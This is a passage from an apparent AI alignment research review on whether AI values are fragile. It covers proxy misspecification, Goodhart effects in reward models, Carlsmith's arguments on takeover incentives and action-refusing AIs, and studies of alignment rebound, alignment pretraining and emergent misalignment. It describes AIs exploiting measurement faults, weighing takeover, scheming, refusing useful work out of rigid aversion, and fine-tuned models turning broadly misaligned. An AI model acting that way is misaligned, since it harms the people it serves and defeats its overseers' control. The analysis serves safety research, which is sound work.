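At first the planner makes the town better off, so the people who set the objective may be pleased with it. Once housing covers more than 50 hectares, each further improvement by the planner's measure makes the town worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the system only two of these to maximise. Whichever two they choose, users and designers together end up worse off than at the start.

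Their main theorem is that for any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push people below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If a law protected 30 hectares of parkland, parkland could not fall that far. The planner would stop at 70 hectares of housing, and welfare would be 2,100, which is higher than when the town began. The theorem also requires that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds if, for example, each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses.

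For a small error to ruin the outcome, the attributes people value must also compete for resources. A commenter under *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody tries to maximise it. If something people value is a by-product of what an AI is maximising, the AI may produce plenty of it even though it isn't part of the AI's objective.

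The theorem doesn't depend on complexity, since the town has only two attributes and leaving out one is enough. But complexity can make an omission more likely. If the designers have a 1 percent chance of overlooking each attribute, they will remember both attributes 98 percent of the time when there are two, but all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts when there are 1,000.

The theorem also doesn't cover an objective that includes every attribute but gives some of them the wrong weight. Suppose the planner maximises housing multiplied by the square root of parks, which gives parks half as much importance as they should have. It will build on about 67 hectares, and welfare will be 2,222, or 89 percent of the maximum. So the town can tolerate a large error in the weight the planner gives parks, as long as it gives them some weight.

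Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the bad result. If the AI leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, improving the others can only make the outcome better. This would be hard in practice, because the AI would have to avoid affecting things that nobody has told it about. People can also keep updating the proxy. In the town, they could ask for housing until there were 50 hectares of it and then tell the planner to stop. This works if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its objective. Using both methods, people can reach the best possible outcome without writing down everything they care about.

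### Rare errors that are very large

An objective can also go wrong without leaving anything out, because measurements contain errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score that an AI receives as

score = V + X

where V is the true value of what the AI does and X is an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Selecting for high scores selects partly for high value and partly for large errors. Which of these dominates depends on how rare extreme errors are.

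Human height has light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Nobody is ten times as tall as average, but some people are a million times as rich as average, because wealth has heavy tails. Formally, a random variable X has heavy tails if, for every positive t, the probability that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) as x grows.

Suppose V has a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of V. The average true value of an outcome with a given score is then roughly as follows:

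| Score | Error also follows the same bell curve | Error has heavy tails (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If the errors are light-tailed, half of a high score reflects real value, so selecting for higher scores keeps producing better outcomes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error, and the outcome is on average barely better than a random one. Kwa and colleagues prove both results for broad classes of distributions.

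They were mainly interested in language models. Developers often train a model to earn high scores from a reward model while penalising it for behaving very differently from the original. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P gives the probabilities of the trained model's outputs and Q those of the original model, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

summed over all possible outputs. The hope is that a model that stays close to the original won't stray into territory where the scores are badly wrong.

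If the errors have heavy tails, this penalty may not help. Suppose the original model produces an output with a score a billion points too high once in 10^18 attempts, and the trained model does so once in a million attempts but otherwise behaves the same. The trained model's average score is 1,000 points higher even though it is no more useful, and its divergence from the original model is only about 0.00004 bits.

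Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models by having them score samples of up to 30,000 sequences of text, some random and some written by a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would rate unusually highly. Producing the best text they found in 1 percent of outputs would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 and required a very large divergence. These results suggest that the errors have light tails too, but they are far from proof, because the researchers could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

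Light tails may not be enough either. Kwa and colleagues' positive result assumes that the size of the error doesn't depend on the true value, which they doubt is so in practice. In their counterexample, V again follows the bell curve. The error is zero when V is below −1 or above 1, and follows a wider bell curve for the mediocre outcomes in between. The errors average zero at every level of value, but nearly all of the highest scores still belong to mediocre outcomes with large errors. They say the average true value approaches 0 as the score rises. It should approach 1, because the best mediocre outcomes need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, but the average still levels off however high the score gets.

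None of this depends on how complex V is either. A camera that counts paperclips could have a rare fault that makes it report a billion of them, and an AI maximising the reported count would look for ways to trigger the fault. More complex values may lead to heavier-tailed errors, because a model of them has more parts that can fail in unusual situations, but these experiments didn't compare simple objectives with complex ones.

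### Fragile to which changes, and under what conditions?

Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one has optimised intensely will be worth very little to the other. He separates this from the question of whether agents who start slightly different would come to agree after enough reflection. He guesses that slightly different versions of the same person would often end up with the same values, in which case even very fragile values might survive some errors in the starting point.

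The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for fragility concerns how widely an AI searches. Among familiar options, a slightly wrong objective and the true one mostly agree. An AI that optimises very hard considers far more options, and the two objectives may be almost unrelated across most of them. The option that scores highest on the wrong objective would then be about as good, on average, as a random arrangement of matter. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because the argument still needs an explanation of when and why the two objectives stop agreeing.

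The argument also sets no minimum difference in values, so it should apply to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that replays the best experience over and over, which Yudkowsky considers almost worthless. Two people who both want to maximise happiness might have slightly different ideas of perfect happiness. If fragility is as severe as the argument implies, even they should dread each other's ideal futures. If it isn't, whatever makes human differences tolerable might also make some errors in an AI's values tolerable, although an AI may differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

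Some pairs of values are not fragile in this way. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be happy with a future run by a paperclip maximiser, though the maximiser would be unhappy with a future that had only one. An AI that cared even slightly about people getting what they want might also leave them a lot, especially if its own goals didn't require many resources.

Carlsmith also distinguishes what an AI would do with the world from whether it would try to take over. If taking over were very easy, an AI that expected to get 99 percent of what it wanted under human control might still do it for the last 1 percent, so fragility would hardly affect the decision. If taking over were risky, fragility could matter more, because the AI would have more reason to take the risk if a small difference between its values and human values made a future run by humans almost worthless to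 it.

Alex Turner criticised the discussion that followed Grace's essay for treating "is value fragile?" as a question with a single answer. He regards fragility as a measure of how much worse an outcome gets when something changes slightly, given a starting point and a process that leads from it to the outcome. Fragility therefore depends on the change and on the process. Changing the utility function of an AI that maximises it relentlessly is different from changing the training of an AI that learns about values from experience.

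Someone who expects a single AI to take over quickly may say that values are fragile, while someone who expects many AIs to gain influence slowly, with people correcting them along the way, may say that they aren't. Turner pointed out that these two could agree completely about human values and about how far an AI's values would be from them.

A milder form of optimisation can make the same error less harmful. One design that Turner mentions, a quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of ordinary plans. If it picks from the top 1 percent, a disastrous plan that would normally come up once in a billion picks will come up at most once in 10 million. A maximiser would choose that plan every time if it scored highest.

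The harm from an error in an AI's values also depends on how much of it people can undo. Grace argued that if AI gains influence gradually, what matters is how strongly it pushes the world away from what people want compared with how strongly they can push back. Companies and political movements already have goals that differ from those of most people, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them. Suppose AI systems move the world 5 units a year away from what people want. If people can undo half of the accumulated gap each year, it will level off at 10 units. If they can undo only 1 percent, it will grow towards 500, even though the AI's values are equally wrong in both cases.

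### Refusing actions instead of optimising outcomes

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a powerful AI with such drives would create a future with almost nothing of value to humans. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely much on his earlier argument that value is fragile, because he thinks current methods are too crude to get as close to human values as that argument assumed.

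Carlsmith replies that an AI's motives don't have to be exactly right unless people want it to optimise the whole future. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a slightly wrong long-term goal would lead to a worthless world if an AI pursued it hard enough. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise "go rogue". Whether an AI behaves this way depends mainly on how it judges its own actions, not on which distant outcomes it prefers.

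An AI that refuses to lie checks whether the action it is considering is a lie. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number of its own, so it would refuse to tell one lie now even if that meant it would tell five later. Carlsmith compares this to recognising photographs of cats. An image classifier may have a strange concept of a cat and still label almost every photograph correctly. Producing the most cat-like image possible requires a much more accurate concept, because the search can exploit any flaw in it.

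Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. This AI might still behave safely. Two honest people may disagree about whether some far-fetched cases count as lying, yet both refuse to lie in every situation they actually face. Even if an AI looked for the most schmonest action it could take, there is no particular reason that action would involve taking over the world. Almost any ambitious long-term goal would give the AI a reason to take over, because power is useful for achieving it. He says nobody has made a good case that small errors in an AI's reasons for refusing an action would lead to disaster as small errors in a long-term goal might.

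His distinction is convincing for an AI that comes across dangerous options only by chance. Suppose an AI wrongly accepts one rogue action in 1,000. If it encounters ten such actions, it has about a 1 percent chance of accepting at least one. But if it considers a million rogue plans while looking for the best way to make money, it will accept about 1,000 of them and may well choose one of those. Its refusals would then face the same kind of pressure as a concept that an AI is trying to maximise.

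Carlsmith considers this one of the main difficulties with his proposal, and calls it the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making a profit over several years. If such an AI refuses to lie, it may find a way to gain power without technically lying. The problem is worst when the AI has very many ways to take over, so Carlsmith wants developers to restrict its options as well as shape its motives. He notes that even an AI with exactly the scruples a human has might find a way to take over that violated none of them.

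The strength of the refusals is also hard to get right. If an AI dislikes lying only a little, it could still lie for a large enough gain. If its aversion is absolute, it may refuse useful work because of a tiny risk of saying something false. Carlsmith expects the aversion will have to be limited and carefully balanced against the AI's other motives. The concept of lying would also have to keep its meaning as the AI's model of the world changes, just as a concept of diamond would.

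Strange motives make all of this harder to predict, and Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on them in an AI smarter than people. He has more hope for AIs of intermediate ability, which could help researchers find safer methods. He is also very worried about scheming, which has no equivalent in cat recognition. A classifier that does well in tests isn't trying to mislead anyone about how it will perform later.

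## Are complex values more easily undone by changes to a trained model?

Developers usually change a model further after it has the values they want. They may round its weights to save memory, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. Any such change could damage the model's values. If complex values break more easily than simple ones, an AI with good values might drift towards a simpler objective without anyone intending it.

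### Why complexity could make values less stable

Simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. A solution that needs many weights to have exact values takes up very little of that space, so a random change to the weights is more likely to move the model away from that solution.

A small calculation shows how this could work. A network's loss measures how badly it does its task. Suppose k independent directions in the space of weights matter to an objective, and the loss rises with the square of the distance x moved along each:

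increase in loss = ½(x₁² + … + x_k²)

Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight then raises the loss by kσ²/2 on average. The same noise raises the loss ten times as much for an objective that constrains 1,000 directions as for one that constrains 100.

But this assumes that the loss rises equally fast in every direction. If it rose 50 times as fast along each of the simpler objective's 100 directions, that objective would be damaged five times as much as the complex one, despite its shorter description.

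Further training also differs from noise because it moves the weights in whatever direction better fits the new data. If the data are unrelated to the model's values, training may not move the weights in the directions that affect those values. If the data conflict with the values, even a solution that occupies a large region of weight space offers little protection, because training keeps moving the weights towards the edge of that region.

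### Measuring complexity by compressing networks

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the size of these regions to description length by combining the minimum description length principle with singular learning theory. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of some data, including the description of the model itself. Singular learning theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

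Suppose a sender has to transmit a trained network, and the receiver will accept any weights whose loss is within ε of the original. If a large share of all possible weights is good enough, a rough description will do. The number of bits needed is about

log₂(total volume / volume within ε)

As ε gets smaller, the volume within ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and each halving of the tolerance adds about λ bits to the description. In the calculation with k directions, λ is k/2. For a network with only two weights, the approximate numbers are:

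| Where the loss is low | λ | Bits for a tolerance of 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| At the bottom of a bowl | 1 | 8 |
| Along a valley, so that one weight doesn't matter | 1/2 | 4 |
| In a region with more complicated redundancy | 1/4 | 2 |

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia suite, which includes copies saved at many points in training. They restricted each weight to a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with their estimate of λ, so models with a larger λ needed more precise weights.

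They also added noise to the weights. When the noise was proportional to the size of each weight, models with a larger λ mostly tolerated less of it, as the mechanism predicts. When the noise was the same size for every weight, the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights grow or shrink during training.

These results support the link between complexity and sensitivity, but the estimate of λ rises as training goes on, so anything else that changes steadily during training could contribute to the correlation. The estimates also depend on the method's settings, and nobody knows the true λ for large language models.

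The bigger limitation is that λ here describes a whole model predicting general text. A model could lose a lot of its other knowledge without its values changing. To learn about its values, researchers would have to measure the loss on data that depend on them.

Values would probably add little to a model that has already learned about people. Urdshals and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adjusting 200 numbers was enough for a language model with 335 million parameters to reach 90 percent of full performance on a new task. The relevant λ measures what the model must add to its existing knowledge, much as the relevant description length is K(V|W), not K(V).

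### Models that return to earlier behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses compression to explain why alignment is fragile, but its explanation depends mainly on the amount of data. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict an enormous amount of text. The examples that teach them to behave well come later and are far fewer.

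Since learning to predict text amounts to learning to compress it, Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a compressor for all its datasets together. A model of limited size does best overall by giving priority to the largest dataset. They prove that when a small new dataset is added, the model gets worse at compressing both the pretraining data D₁ and the alignment data D₂, and that

change for D₂ / change for D₁ ≈ size of D₁ / size of D₂

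If a model had a trillion words of pretraining data and 10 million words of alignment data, its fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring, the alignment data, further.

The proof assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data. It also treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets at once, but in practice pretraining comes first, then alignment, then the new data. This order could matter a great deal.

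Their experiments looked for two effects. To test the first, whether models resist alignment, they fine-tuned three language models and saved copies at three stages. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions used different texts, so the lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

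To test the other effect, which they call rebound, they trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. They then trained each model on a smaller number of negative reviews. The models trained on the largest number of positive examples began with the highest scores, lost them fastest and ended up with the lowest. Scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Tests with safe and unsafe conversations showed the same pattern.

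Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a steeper initial fall and a slower decline afterwards. It was also stronger in copies of one small model that had seen 3 trillion tokens of pretraining text than in copies that had seen 2 trillion. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

None of this shows that human values are complex. The theorem has no term for the complexity of what a dataset teaches, so 10 million words about justice would be just as vulnerable as 10 million words about always sounding cheerful. The film review results support this, because a positive tone is a simple aim and the models lost it much as they lost safe behaviour.

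Larger models rebounded more, which also counts against complexity as the explanation. A larger model probably has a better concept of human values, so specifying those values should take fewer additional bits. If values were unstable because they take many bits to specify, they should be more stable in larger models. Larger models may rebound more because they learn anything faster, including the opposite of what they learned before.

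A model can also lose a behaviour but keep traces of it. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model on positive film reviews, then reversed the training until its score returned to its starting value. The model still predicted the original positive reviews better than a model that had never trained on them. Models given more of the first training mostly kept a stronger trace, and they relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards the pretraining data doesn't explain why these traces remain.

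### Values introduced during pretraining

If alignment is fragile because it uses so little data, developers could try teaching values during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1 percent of the training text was invented documents about AIs that behave well when a lot is at stake. They tested the models on questions that offered two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the AI's own goals.

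The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, and the model with the extra documents 9 percent. On questions the documents didn't cover, the figures were 40 and 6 percent. Both models then went through the same further training in following instructions and being safe. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, and the other model 9 percent.

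Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming. The models kept roughly the same level of misalignment throughout, whatever text they were first trained on. This is evidence against Ji and colleagues' prediction, which applies to training on any new data. But the new training was unrelated to good behaviour, whereas the rebound experiments trained models directly towards the opposite behaviour.

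Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well as including about ten times as many throughout. After the later safety training, the model that saw them only at the end chose the bad action 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the model that saw them throughout. These models are small by current standards, each was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is a limited test of values.

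Other work found that harmless training can remove good behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a model trained to think using a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to harm people or copy itself elsewhere in test scenarios. Further fine-tuning on ordinary material could erase this behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behaviour survived better if the model had also had midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which it reads documents about the intended values. Mixing in the model's own answers to ordinary questions from the start also helped.

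In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers used midtraining to give an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. Later training in helpfulness significantly weakened this compassion, but later training in coding preserved it. The description length of the compassion was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that helpfulness competes with compassion for the same internal representations.

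The timing of safety data in pretraining may matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested models after fine-tuning on mathematics. With an ordinary text-generation method, the safest models were those whose safety data had started about 20 percent of the way through pretraining. With another method, SafeBeam, the safest had received the data from the beginning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns abilities, not values, but it gives a reason to test models again after later training, because two models that are equally good at something when they first learn it can differ a lot in how much they retain.

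### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour starts misbehaving in unrelated situations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured this in three versions of a model, each fine-tuned on a single subject. The researchers asked each version 168 questions outside its subject, eight times each:

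| Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 of 1,344 (26.8%) |
| Finance | 464 of 1,344 (34.5%) |
| Sports | 367 of 1,344 (27.3%) |

The three versions seem to have changed in similar ways. The researchers compared good answers with bad ones that the medical version had written. On ten pairs set aside for checking, the finance and sports versions had shifted towards the bad answers about as much as the medical version had.

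The values that Tice and colleagues introduced in pretraining persisted through 730 million tokens of unrelated training. But every model became broadly misaligned when they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sports. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship.

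A preference for simpler rules could explain why a model learns to behave badly in general when all its examples are about medicine. If the model already has a general concept of harmful advice, "give harmful advice" is a simpler rule than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model needs 20 bits to pick out harmful advice and another 20 to restrict it to medicine. Both rules fit the medical examples equally well, but if each extra bit halves a rule's weight, the broad rule is favoured by about a million to one.

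Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a different solution by varying the learning-rate schedule in one narrow fine-tuning. None of the strong runs both fitted the training data as well and stayed better behaved in general. This fits the idea that the narrow solution is harder to reach, although other methods might find it. The researchers also found that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly, so how the misbehaviour spreads depends partly on what the model has already learned.

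Models sometimes learn a narrow rule rather than a broad one. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, and then asked it about other subjects. It boxed only 10 percent of those answers, so it had mostly learned to box answers only in mathematics. This is probably because boxed answers are a convention in mathematics, which the model would already have seen in its pretraining text. When the training answers also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 95 percent. A sentence that had nothing to do with boxes raised it to 63 percent, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain.

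*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that earlier exposure can matter. The researchers built a small artificial world of 96 combinations of subject and task, each with an aligned and a misaligned way of responding. They trained models to respond in the aligned way, then briefly trained them to misbehave in one combination. For an easy task, the amount of misbehaviour the models had seen in pretraining made little difference to how far it spread. For a task that was harder to learn, the misbehaviour seemed to spread only if the models had seen it in pretraining.

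In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other ways. If the model stored honesty, kindness and caution separately, this training should damage only a few of them. The wider damage suggests that many values depend on something they share, such as a single direction for goodness. The values may therefore be fragile because the model represents them simply, rather than because they are complex. A shared direction would make human values quick to specify in a model that already understands them, but it could also make them quick to reverse, since reversing the direction takes only a few bits, however long a full description of the values would be.

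The damage may be harder to repair than to cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work in which later fine-tuning fixed a model's behaviour in situations that resembled a chat but not in others.

### A complicated charter and a simple goal

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the same model either a fairly complicated objective or a simple one, then tried to override it. They invented a job in which the model chooses one of five trading ships for a voyage, either by a charter with seven clauses or by profit. In midtraining, one copy read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit.

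Both copies then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In tests where they led to different choices, each copy nearly always followed the goal from its documents. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, replaced by ones that clearly favoured the other goal:

| Goal in the documents | Followed it without conflicting examples | Followed it with 2 percent conflicting examples |
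|---|---|---|
| Seven-clause charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The odds of following the charter fell by a factor of about 60, compared with about 13 for profit. This would fit the idea that complex objectives are easier to undo, but there are other explanations. The two copies received different perturbations. Examples that favour profit teach a simple rule, which a model can probably learn from 164 cases, while examples that favour the charter teach several rules at once. The models may also have favoured profit from the start. In a related test with reinforcement learning, another model came to prefer profit slightly even after reading about the charter.

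The conflicting examples determined most of the model's choices, even though the documents outweighed them by more than 2,000 to 1. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger dataset has more influence. The examples came later and showed the model exactly what to do in the situations it would face.

In conversation, the copy that now chose by profit could still recite the charter's clauses, and it stated a preference for following rules about as often as before. In the reinforcement learning test, the model sometimes quoted the charter while reasoning and then chose the profitable ship anyway. The long part of the objective, the content of the charter, was still in the world model. The pointer had changed, and a pointer to the charter need not be much longer than a pointer to profit.

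A long list of rules did cause a different problem, because the more rules an objective has, the more likely it is that the training examples leave some out. Baines and colleagues trained a model on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, after it had read about all seven. It followed those five almost perfectly but obeyed the other two only 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read the charter. In a second, smaller model, reading about the charter raised the figure only from 26 to 37 percent.

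### An experiment that would separate complexity from data

None of these studies measures the description lengths of different objectives and compares them under the same perturbation. Baines and colleagues' invented job would be a good starting point, because its rules are fictional and therefore new to the model. Researchers could write charters with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 clauses and train a copy of the same model on each until all the copies were equally accurate. They could then estimate each charter's description length relative to the model by measuring how far the change in the weights can be compressed before the copy stops following the charter.

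Researchers would then change every copy in the same way, by adding the same amount of noise, rounding the weights to the same precision, or training on the same unrelated text. They should avoid training on conflicting examples, because these would differ from one charter to another. If complexity makes objectives unstable, the copies with longer charters should fail with less noise. They should score each clause separately as well as the final choice, because a choice that depends on 16 clauses has more ways to go wrong even if no single clause is less stable.

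Longer charters would also need more training, so the researchers should run the experiment twice, once with the same total number of examples for every charter and once with the same number per clause. If the longer charters were less stable only when the totals were equal, the likely cause would be too little data per clause.

To test which kind of complexity matters, the experiment could add a 16-clause charter that appeared thousands of times in the model's pretraining data as a single, named set of rules. This charter would need a long description from scratch but only a short one for this model. If it withstood noise as well as the one-clause charter, stability would depend on complexity relative to what the model already knows. If it failed as early as the unfamiliar 16-clause charter, the length of the full description would matter even for familiar content.

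Researchers could run a rougher version of this experiment with real values. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers wrote 5,000 prompts for each of 66 values, kept only the answers that expressed the value, and fine-tuned models on one value at a time. Adding the same noise to each of those models would show which values are lost first, and whether those values took the most information to instil.
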